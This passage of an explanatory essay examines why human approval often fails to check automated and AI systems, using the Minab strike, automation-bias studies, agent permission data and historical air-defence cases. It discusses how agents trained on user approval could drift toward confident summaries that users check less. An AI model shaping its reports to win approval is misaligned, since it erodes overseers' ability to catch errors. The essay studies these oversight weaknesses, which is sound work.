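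Former military officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame for the strike because people had given Maven outdated data. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times much the same, though he had no inside knowledge of the strike. CNN's early reporting also supports this view. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that Central Command created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information.

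All of these statements may be true, but they don't show how effective a check the approval was. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders who bypassed the warnings knew that the records were old and accepted the risk, which is different from approving a target without knowing there was anything to check. But if the same warning appeared on a large share of the records, the commanders could not have used it to identify which site had become a school. The operators at Milford Haven had a similar problem when most of their alarms had high priority.

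Adding more people to approve a target does not solve the problem of an outdated record if they all rely on that record. Suppose four reviewers each have an even chance of spotting an error. If they check different evidence and their mistakes are unrelated, all four will miss it about 6% of the time. If they all read the same outdated record, and nothing in it looks wrong, they will all miss the error. According to Human Rights Watch, US forces had in recent years used several intelligence sources and teams that advised on the civilian surroundings. These sources and teams gave reviewers information that a single database might not contain.

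Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The officials' accounts of Minab support this concern. People approved that strike, so a rule requiring a person to approve every strike would not have changed the outcome.

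Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Central Command, told a panel in March that a commander, not a machine or a software engineer, would ultimately bear responsibility. Being answerable for mistakes gives commanders a reason to insist on better checks, but not the staff or time to carry them out.

### Speed compared with other causes

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but people could have had longer to approve each one because planners had prepared many of them earlier. Minab, for example, had been in the records for years. Singh's total of more than 2,000 targets in four days suggests that the pace fell to about 330 a day after the first day. This would make sense if much of the first day's list was ready before the war, though the supply of aircraft and missiles may also have mattered.

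If a proper review took 30 minutes per target, one team would have needed 500 hours to review 1,000 targets. Ten teams could have finished in five ten-hour days. The software may have saved enough time for this, since cutting half an hour of preparation from each target would free 500 hours.

The cuts to Central Command's civilian-harm team look important by this measure. One specialist spending half an hour on each of the 1,000 targets would need more than 12 weeks at 40 hours a week. Ten specialists sharing the list would need just over a week, or less if they checked only fixed sites with old records.

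Longer campaigns need a steady supply of reviewers. US forces had struck 13,000 targets by the end of the first month of the war, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). If a team had spent half an hour reviewing each target, the work would have taken 6,500 team-hours, or about 27 teams working eight hours every day of that month.

Bad data was probably the most basic cause of the strike. A correct record should have kept the school off the target list, however fast the planners worked. Even a slow review could have approved the school as a target if everyone had only reread the old record in the database. People had nearly seven years after the analyst's note to correct the entry, so the speed of the 2026 war does not explain this part of the failure.

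The schedule still mattered, because it left little time to find errors that had built up over years. The attackers had also largely chosen it themselves. Planners had a military reason to strike many targets at once, since launchers can move and aircraft can take off once a war begins. That reason is weaker for a building that would still be there the following week, although any people or equipment inside could have left.

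Updating the records of mobile targets first was a reasonable way to use scarce time, but striking fixed sites that nobody had checked was a mistake. Commanders could have left those sites off the first day's list until someone looked at a recent satellite image. This would have reduced the number of strikes and perhaps the surprise, but it would not have required a slower response to any Iranian missile.

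The benefits of hitting so many sites immediately are also uncertain. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". By July, Cooper had reportedly told the government that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking US forces in November. This suggests that US forces had time to leave some doubtful fixed targets for later, although the early strikes may have prevented worse attacks.

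Maven's speed therefore looks like a contributing cause. It removed hours of preparation during which someone might have noticed the school, and some staff seem to have relied on Maven for a check it did not make. But the officials gave at least as much weight to outdated records, missing specialists and a hurried order. The released report could change this assessment, particularly if it shows what Maven displayed and how long each reviewer spent on the site.

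United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and said the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. How much verification is feasible depends partly on the schedule, which the attackers had largely set themselves.

### Checking the result

In the last stage of the targeting process, the people who approve strikes can learn from their mistakes. US forces normally assess a noteworthy strike in three phases. According to Cohen, analysts finished the first two within a week of the Minab strike and found that the United States was responsible. The third phase is usually a review of all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence, but nobody had ordered it by early July.

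A US official told CNN that the Pentagon's internal investigation was meant to replace the third phase, and that the two could not run at the same time. One of CNN's sources said they could have. Sources also said that Central Command had allowed only a handful of officers to see what investigators learned from interviews, although commanders still ordering strikes could have used it. Without that information, other people working on targets could repeat the same mistake.

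The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. The official said the later delay came from a need to investigate further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had still not released it on 26 November, according to O'Connor.

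Members of Congress have tried to force the report's release. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, but that deadline may have little effect while the Pentagon says the investigation is still under way. The Senate's draft bill is also meant to compel the report's release.

Larry Lewis, who founded the Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence at the Center for Naval Analyses, has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm. He told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions nobody had challenged, and that AI could speed up such errors if it only copied existing tasks. He thought checking the results afterwards mattered more than whether a person or a machine had made the decision. He added that armed forces do not get tools for preventing civilian harm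 because they rarely ask for them.

Palantir built one such tool after the strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag errors or reasons not to attack, and that it has already caught some anomalies. Software could check 1,000 targets this way far faster than any team of people. But to catch a case like Minab, the software would need recent satellite images or the analyst's 2019 note, because the main database still described the school as a military site.

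## What supervising fast automation does to people

When a program checks 1,000 targets or diagnoses a failed pump, somebody still has to notice its mistakes. Organisations usually give this job to a person with the authority to overrule it. Research on aircraft, control rooms and, more recently, AI suggests that people can keep this authority while losing the ability to use it well.

### The ironies of automation

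The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers often automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable, but leave those operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Usually the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails. Failures are rare, so the operator gets little practice. When they do take over, something is probably wrong with the plant, so they need more skill than usual.

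Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring an "impossible task". A company installs a computer because the computer can decide faster than the operator and take more information into account. The operator therefore can't check each decision as the computer makes it, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But an operator whose judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions may not be able to tell which ones to accept.

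Her argument is strongest where checking an answer is as hard as finding it, but checking is often easier. An operator who could not have diagnosed a failed pump can still see whether the temperature drops once the backup starts.

Requiring people to look at readings also doesn't ensure that they think about what they see. Plants have long had operators copy readings into a log to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

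### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is understandable because checking takes time and usually confirms what the machine proposed. If the plant's software is right 99 times in 100 and each check takes three minutes, an operator spends about five hours checking for each mistake found. Skipping the checks may be sensible if a mistake would ruin one batch, but not if it would destroy the reactor. People who see a recommendation before forming their own view also tend to settle on an answer close to it, which psychologists call anchoring.

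Researchers measure automation bias by giving people an aid that is wrong in a few cases. They count errors of omission, in which a person misses an event because the aid did not report it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students simulated flight tasks with gauges that were always accurate. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had the aid responded 59% of the time, while students who had only the gauges responded to the same events 97% of the time. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

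Automation also misleads experts, though less often than it misleads less experienced people. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast scans after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

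People can also rely on a machine too little. Bainbridge cites a study in which performance got worse with a computer's help, because operators still made every decision themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

### Losing track of the situation

Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, defined situation awareness as perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Researchers can measure it by stopping a simulation without warning, blanking the screens and asking the operator what was going on.

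Endsley and Esin Kiris tested what automation does to this awareness in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Volunteers did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning. Some decided alone, some received advice or supervised the program's choices, and some left everything to it. Then the program failed, and everyone had to decide alone. Those who had left everything to the program took longer. They had noticed much the same facts as the others but were worse at saying what those facts meant. The loss was smaller for people who had kept a part in the decisions. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive work.

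The delay adds to the time the operator needs when the least time is available. According to Bainbridge, operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The operator of the invented reactor has eight minutes from the first alarm.

Automation can also delay that alarm. Bainbridge warned that an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. If the reactor's pump weakens gradually, the controller may keep opening the coolant valve to hold the temperature at 80°C. The operator sees nothing unusual until the valve is fully open and the temperature starts to climb, with no reserve of cooling left.

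Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments of this kind, each comparing at least two degrees of automation, in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). Few of the original papers gave the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis used rank correlations, which show how consistently one thing rises or falls with another. A correlation of +1 means that more automation always came with a higher score, and −1 that it always came with a lower one.

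| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally improved routine work but made failures harder to handle. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls farther. The trade-off looked sharpest when software went from only analysing information to also choosing the action. In experiments that compared these two levels, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90, but that figure seems to rest on only two experiments.

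Jamieson and Skraaning, who study control rooms, doubt that such experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. Most of the 18 experiments used students on simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning did not find the trade-off in their own tests with nuclear plant operators in a realistic simulator. Onnasch and colleagues replied that those tests had not properly examined what happens when automation fails. Laboratory experiments seem to establish the direction of the effect fairly well, but nobody can tell from them how many minutes an experienced crew would lose.

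Average performance can improve even while the most dangerous cases get worse. Suppose software cuts the time the reactor's operator needs from six minutes to two on 99 faults out of 100. On the one fault the software gets wrong, the operator needs nine minutes, one more than is available, because the operator has lost track of the plant. The average time still falls to just over two minutes.

### Losing the skill

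A supervisor who loses track of a situation can catch up within minutes or hours, but a lost skill takes much longer to recover. Bainbridge explained the loss by noting that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Experienced operators, she wrote, move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct repeatedly. An expert who has only watched for years may start to perform like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged an adjustment.

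Researchers measure the loss of skill by testing people without the machine. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots still flew well by hand, even when they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Bainbridge's worry about physical skill may therefore be less serious for people who once learned it thoroughly, but supervisors depend mostly on mental skills.

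Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies (*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, 2025). In examinations without AI, experienced doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The fall took only months. However, the study was not a randomised experiment, and the centres did many more colonoscopies in the later period, so tiredness or differences between patients could explain part of the fall.

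Organisations can easily overlook this loss of skill, because results stay good as long as the machine works. New staff may never learn it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of 1983 were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

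### Whether a reviewer makes decisions better

People who supervise imperfectly could still make a system more accurate. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, examines this using 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It compares people working with AI against the better of the two working alone.

On average, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better partner alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. This effect is small; a typical result from a combination would beat about 41% of the results from the better partner alone. Combining them produced a gain of 0.46 standard deviations where people alone beat the AI, and a loss of 0.54 where the AI alone beat people. Combinations tended to lose on tasks that involved choosing between options, and did better on creative tasks, such as producing text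 or images. Only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, though, and the average gain on them was too uncertain to rule out no gain.

Simple arithmetic shows how a reviewer who catches many errors can still make matters worse. Let the machine be wrong in a share e of cases. The reviewer corrects a share c of its errors, but also replaces a share f of its correct decisions with wrong ones. The reviewer improves accuracy only if

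c × e > f × (1 − e).

If a machine is wrong 5% of the time and its reviewer catches half of the errors, the reviewer reduces total errors only by wrongly overruling fewer than 2.6% of the machine's correct decisions. If the machine improves until it is wrong 0.5% of the time, that limit falls to 0.25%. A reviewer whose performance stays the same can therefore start adding more errors than they remove.

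But accuracy is a poor measure when one kind of error is much worse than the other. If approving a bad strike is 100 times as harmful as refusing a good one, a reviewer who catches half the better machine's errors is worthwhile even if they refuse up to a quarter of its good targets. A reviewer at the reactor can't be allowed as many wrong refusals, because wrongly refusing to start the backup pump is as dangerous as wrongly starting something else.

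The experiments Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed predate current AI models, and in nearly all of them a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output. AI has since overtaken people on many more tasks, and their results suggest this would make it more common for people working with AI to do worse than the AI alone. They also found that people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, so an organisation that has no AI it can trust to work alone still has good reason to give its staff AI to work with.

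### Approving what an AI agent does

An AI agent may ask its user to approve each step of a task, such as editing a file or running a command. These approvals leave records that researchers studying control rooms rarely had. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

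Finding out whether users are checking requests requires giving them one they should refuse. A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, since most requests are probably safe and routine. People also reject plans they just don't like, so a rejection doesn't mean that the user caught an error.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, it changed one request to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

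The decline fits what *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to repeated requests. But five in six testers missed the command even early on, so fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure. The people who reached 50 requests may also have been those who clicked through fastest. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most requests with an automated check.

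Many users avoid permission requests altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission checks switched off. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them may have deliberately moved from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (on the loop). Their more frequent interruptions suggest that they were still watching, but not that they stopped the right actions.

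Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say that users have to pursue their own goal while judging the safety of every step, and that agents produce plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them. Users therefore take shortcuts. For example, developers in one study they cite treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Users also practise the underlying work less and become worse at judging it.

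They also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents on signals such as user approval. Suppose users approve 90% of plans that list doubts in detail and 98% of plans that come with a short, confident summary. Training for approval would favour the confident summaries even if users caught fewer errors with them, and users would then have even less reason to look closely.

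The evidence for these steps varies. Mitchell and colleagues cite measurements of people following wrong advice, the Polish colonoscopy study, and early findings of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also rely on developers' accounts of struggling to stay attentive. Brain connectivity during essay writing is weak evidence of whether someone would spot a dangerous command. The feedback loop is mostly a prediction, and they describe it as potential. To establish the main claim, researchers would need to spend months following people who supervise agents, and count how many planted errors those people catch at the start and at the end.

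"Degrades" also covers two kinds of harm: reduced attention and lack of skill. A tired supervisor may recover after a break, as Mackworth's volunteers largely did after half an hour's rest, but a break will not help someone who has forgotten how to do the work or never learned it. The approval figures concern attention within a session, while the colonoscopy figures concern skill.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often as part of a long plan already under way. That difference is real, but users might still adapt by learning which few actions deserve attention and ignoring the rest. This could be good supervision even if it looked like fatigue in the records. However, 5% of Anthropic's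 testers refused the dangerous command late in a session, which suggests that most had not learned to do this.

### Rules that require a person

Governments often respond to doubts about an automated system by requiring a person to oversee it, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that such rules can do harm.

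Green cites evidence that people can't reliably do what oversight policies ask of them, such as recognising an algorithm's mistakes and overruling only those. He argues that the policies therefore provide little protection, but make a faulty or controversial system easier to adopt, because an agency can answer critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. They also move the blame for errors from the agency and its supplier to that official. He would require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

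Requiring a person to check an AI system's work may provide little oversight if that person has too little time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, told twelve workshop participants that university regulations required a person to check an AI system's marking. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about other approaches, such as looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline marks. The workshops collected opinions and did not compare how many errors each approach caught.

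Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed four conditions for effective oversight, which Faas and colleagues draw on. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, control over their own attention and behaviour, and the motivation to do the job well. A rule that gives someone the final decision secures only the power to intervene. Automation bias, lost awareness and lost skill reduce the overseer's knowledge, and fatigue reduces their control over their attention.

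Defenders of oversight reply that Green's evidence mostly concerns badly designed oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. It can do this if the person takes over when the machine fails, detects its errors, or works with it so that together they outperform either alone. A reviewer who catches serious errors but also overrules many harmless decisions would not meet the last of these conditions and might still prevent a disaster. Overseers can also examine a month of decisions together and find that a system treats one group unfairly, which no single case would reveal.

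The evidence supports part of this reply. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study gave the correct rating in nearly half the cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong, and in Vaccaro's data, combinations of people and AI did well where people were the better judges. These findings show that oversight can catch errors, but they don't show that a given official with a given workload does catch them. The reply is therefore compatible with Green's demand that agencies test their oversight before relying on it, and Gaube and colleagues themselves warn of designs that give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

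Suppose a test shows that an agency's decisions are equally accurate with and without a reviewer, but the reviewer signs each one and answers for it. The agency then pays for the reviewer's time without reducing errors. The reviewer may still protect the agency, which can blame them for a mistake that began with old data or poor design. The people who could fix the data or design then have less reason to, and the next reviewer may approve the same mistake. Members of the public may also accept a system they would otherwise oppose, because they believe somebody is checking it.

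Human review can be valuable for reasons other than accuracy. Someone who has lost a benefit may want to explain their circumstances to a person who can change the decision. Nominal approval doesn't provide this either, because the official needs the time and freedom to listen.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the operator of an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", in a 2019 article of that name. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver, the operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the system and its makers. She argues that such operators often had limited control over what happened, though she doesn't claim they are always blameless.

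A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how difficult it can be to divide the blame. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's operator had been looking at her phone, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also found that Uber had done too little to prevent operators from becoming complacent, and had increased the risk by cutting each car's crew from two people to one. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

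## Decisions given to machines in advance

The operator of the Uber test car was supposed to catch each mistake as the car made it. Engineers can instead decide in advance what a machine should do and let it act without human approval. People have delegated decisions this way for more than a century where a decision is needed in less than a second.

People who delegate a decision to a machine must choose the conditions under which it acts, where and for how long it may act, and what it may do. In a hypothetical plant, engineers might let the software start the backup pump when cooling flow stays below half its normal rate for five seconds. They might limit this to one reactor, and only while that reactor is hotter than 60°C. Engineers can discuss the rule for months, but the software then applies it to every case without anyone judging the individual fault.

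The opportunities to prevent mistakes also come earlier.

| Failure | Example in the plant | When someone could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong condition | Flow falls to 60%, which is too little to cool the reactor but does not start the pump | When writing the rule |
| Wrong reading | A faulty sensor shows normal flow after the pump has stopped | When choosing and testing sensors |
| Veto without time | Operators have 20 seconds to cancel an action but need 30 to notice it | When setting the countdown |

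### Relays, reactors and airliners

A protective relay disconnects a power line when lightning or a fallen tree causes a short circuit. A common type divides the voltage at its end of the line by the current. The result, called impedance, is lower when the fault is closer. On a 100-kilometre line with an impedance of 40 ohms, a short circuit halfway along gives a reading of about 20 ohms. Engineers might set the relay to open a switch immediately at any reading below 32 ohms, which covers the nearest 80 kilometres. For faults that seem farther away, it waits about half a second so that a relay closer to the fault can act first.

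The relay and switch together take about a tenth of a second to disconnect a line, while a person who is ready and waiting needs at least 0.2 seconds to press a key when a lamp lights up. But the condition set in advance for disconnecting the line can be wrong. During the North American blackout of August 2003, a relay in Ohio disconnected a major line that had no short circuit, because heavy current and low voltage produced the same reading as a distant fault.

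Nuclear reactors shut down automatically when readings such as power, pressure or coolant flow cross set limits. To guard against wrong readings, designers often use three sensors and have the reactor shut down when at least two detect that a limit has been crossed. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a real fault and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm. If their errors are independent, the two-out-of-three rule cuts both chances to about 0.03%. A rule that required only one alarm would almost never miss a fault, but it would raise the chance of a false shutdown to about 3%. These figures don't hold if one problem can affect all three sensors, such as a blockage in a pipe they share.

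A reactor that has shut down still needs cooling, because its fuel at first gives off about 6% of its full-power heat. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, says safety systems should start automatically for any fault that develops in less than about 30 minutes. They should also have enough capacity, such as stored water, to work unaided for those 30 minutes. In the safety analysis, the plant's owner may not count on anything operators do during that time.

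International standards broadly agree on 30 minutes but differ on when the period starts. WENRA, an association of western European nuclear regulators, counts from the event that causes the fault, while ONR counts from when the operators learn of it. If a leak starts at noon and the first alarm sounds at 12:10, the analysis can assume that operators will act from 12:30 under WENRA's rule and from 12:40 under ONR's. The guide also quotes the IAEA's *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, which gives 30 minutes for control-room actions and 60 for work elsewhere in the plant. The IAEA offers these as examples and expects figures to be justified for each design.

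Thirty minutes is a cautious design assumption, and regulators allow exceptions. WENRA lets a plant rely on operators acting sooner if the owner justifies it and the operators regularly practise the action in a full simulator. ONR does not apply the thirty-minute period to severe accidents, and accepts that owners of simpler facilities may be able to justify not using it.

ONR also expects designs that let operators start a safety function before the automatic system does, but not cancel a correct one. At Three Mile Island, emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident. About two and a half minutes later, the operators sharply reduced the flow because they thought the reactor had too much water. A lock that prevented this could also stop an operator from cancelling an action triggered by a bad sensor. Designers can accept that risk where an unnecessary action costs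 money and a missed one could melt the core.

Large airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates the time until they come closest. Two aircraft six nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots reach that point in 24 seconds. TCAS issues an instruction to climb or descend between about 15 and 35 seconds ahead, depending on altitude, and the systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that they don't send both in the same direction. On most aircraft a pilot flies the manoeuvre, so a person is formally part of the decision. But pilots are expected to start within about five seconds, and the real judgement was made beforehand by those who set the rule that pilots should obey.

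International rules now state clearly that pilots should follow TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, when it conflicts with a controller. The rule was less clear on 1 July 2002, when a Russian airliner and a cargo plane approached each other over Überlingen in Germany. An air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, without the controller's knowledge, TCAS instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

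Each of these systems has a narrow task and guards against a hazard that engineers understand well. The default action is also reasonably safe, because disconnecting a line, shutting down a reactor or changing altitude slightly seldom does much harm if it was unnecessary. People can test the systems repeatedly, and with hazards such as short circuits, there is no opponent trying to deceive them.

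Air defence has few of these advantages. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks notes that automated air defences complete engagements without human intervention, but only in a narrow range of situations and within limits people set beforehand. Even in those situations, an enemy can try to look harmless. There is also no safe default, since firing can kill friendly forces or civilians, and holding fire can let an attack kill the people the system protects.

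### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a system that combined radar tracking, displays and weapons control, but the crew identified the aircraft and decided to fire. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed the sequence of events from the ship's recordings.

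| Time (GMT) | Distance in nautical miles | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Radar detects the airliner after take-off |
| 06:50 | Under 40 | Crew members hear that it is an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 28 | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 | Captain William Rogers holds fire |
| 06:53 | 15–16 | Another US ship gives the last civilian-frequency warning |
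| 06:54 | 8 | Missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet |

The identification error probably began when a crew member selected the airliner on his screen but left the equipment that reads identification signals pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds. Military aircraft also used that airport, and one on the ground may have sent the signal that he attributed to the airliner.

The recordings show the airliner climbing throughout. But in the 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, a crew member reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new evidence to fit it.

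Rogers made the decision seven minutes and five seconds after the ship first detected the aircraft. Nearly half that time had passed before he learned of a possible threat, which left him about three minutes and 40 seconds to decide. He was also directing a gun battle with Iranian boats.

Checking the altitude would have taken seconds, so speed doesn't fully explain the error. The officer advising Rogers on air threats could have read the altitude from his console, but he relied on what crew members told him. Rogers's large screens did not show altitude in real time. A better display might have let Rogers check the altitude himself in the same few minutes.

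Senior officers disagreed about how much the error mattered. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the false report of a descent may have been decisive. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was, because without it the aircraft would still have been unidentified, silent and approaching. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who ran the inquiry, wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer.

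Even if Fogarty was right, an automatic system might also have shot down the airliner. It would have done so under a rule to fire on any unidentified aircraft that ignored warnings and came within ten miles. The decision would have been safer with accurate readings and a rule that gave them enough weight.

The crew had little time partly because of where the ship was. Crowe wrote that the system's long-range radar normally gives a crew more time to decide, but that operating close to an airfield can severely reduce this advantage. The *Vincennes* had moved towards the boats that morning, and Crowe acknowledged in 1992 that it had been in Iranian waters. Once the airliner took off, the time left to decide depended on its speed and its distance from the ship, which was short because of these earlier choices.

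The US Department of Defense inquiry found no negligence by US personnel and assigned part of the responsibility to Iran. The recorded data are more trustworthy than this verdict, because the US armed forces were judging their own conduct and lacked evidence they had requested from Iran. The data also contradicted the first official account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had first described the aircraft as diving and outside its normal air corridor, but the inquiry found that it had been climbing inside the corridor.

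### Patriot in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the software of Patriot, a US Army system for shooting down missiles and aircraft, misidentified two friendly aircraft as missiles. On 22 March (GMT), a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base and killed its crew of two. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. On 2 April, another Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had classified that aircraft as a ballistic missile.

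The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot missile crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence and followed their rules of engagement. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but the US Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

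Several earlier decisions had made this trust dangerous. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, although the British board of inquiry thought they should have matched the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado did not answer Patriot's electronic "friend or foe" query, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery had not loaded the codes for another version of the query, which all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of nearby aircraft.

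According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, crews would need Patriot's largely automatic procedure in a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq they faced only nine ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile.

The same classifier can be safe to obey in one campaign and dangerous in another, because the share of its alarms that are false depends on the ratio of friendly flights to missiles. In the Iraq campaign, a system that recognised every missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would have correctly identified nine missiles and wrongly flagged about four aircraft, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. In an attack with 500 missiles and 500 friendly flights, the same system's false alarms would be negligible.

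Success rates also depend on what people count. Patriot units engaged all nine missiles, with eight successes and one probable success. But Hawley (2007) points out in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The same two errors amount to about one in 20,000 coalition flights.

John Hawley, of the US Army Research Laboratory, warned against blaming the operators too much. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the information did not reach crews' training or procedures. Crews practised routine drills more than judgement, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. The crews' role had gradually changed from operating the system to supervising it, but their training had not changed to match.

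Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports another reason, given in an Army briefing. Twelve years of training mainly on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of aircraft. The crews were therefore affected by automation bias and weakened skills as well as a short deadline.

The Tornado and *Vincennes* cases point to opposite mistakes.

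| | *Vincennes*, 1988 | Tornado, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
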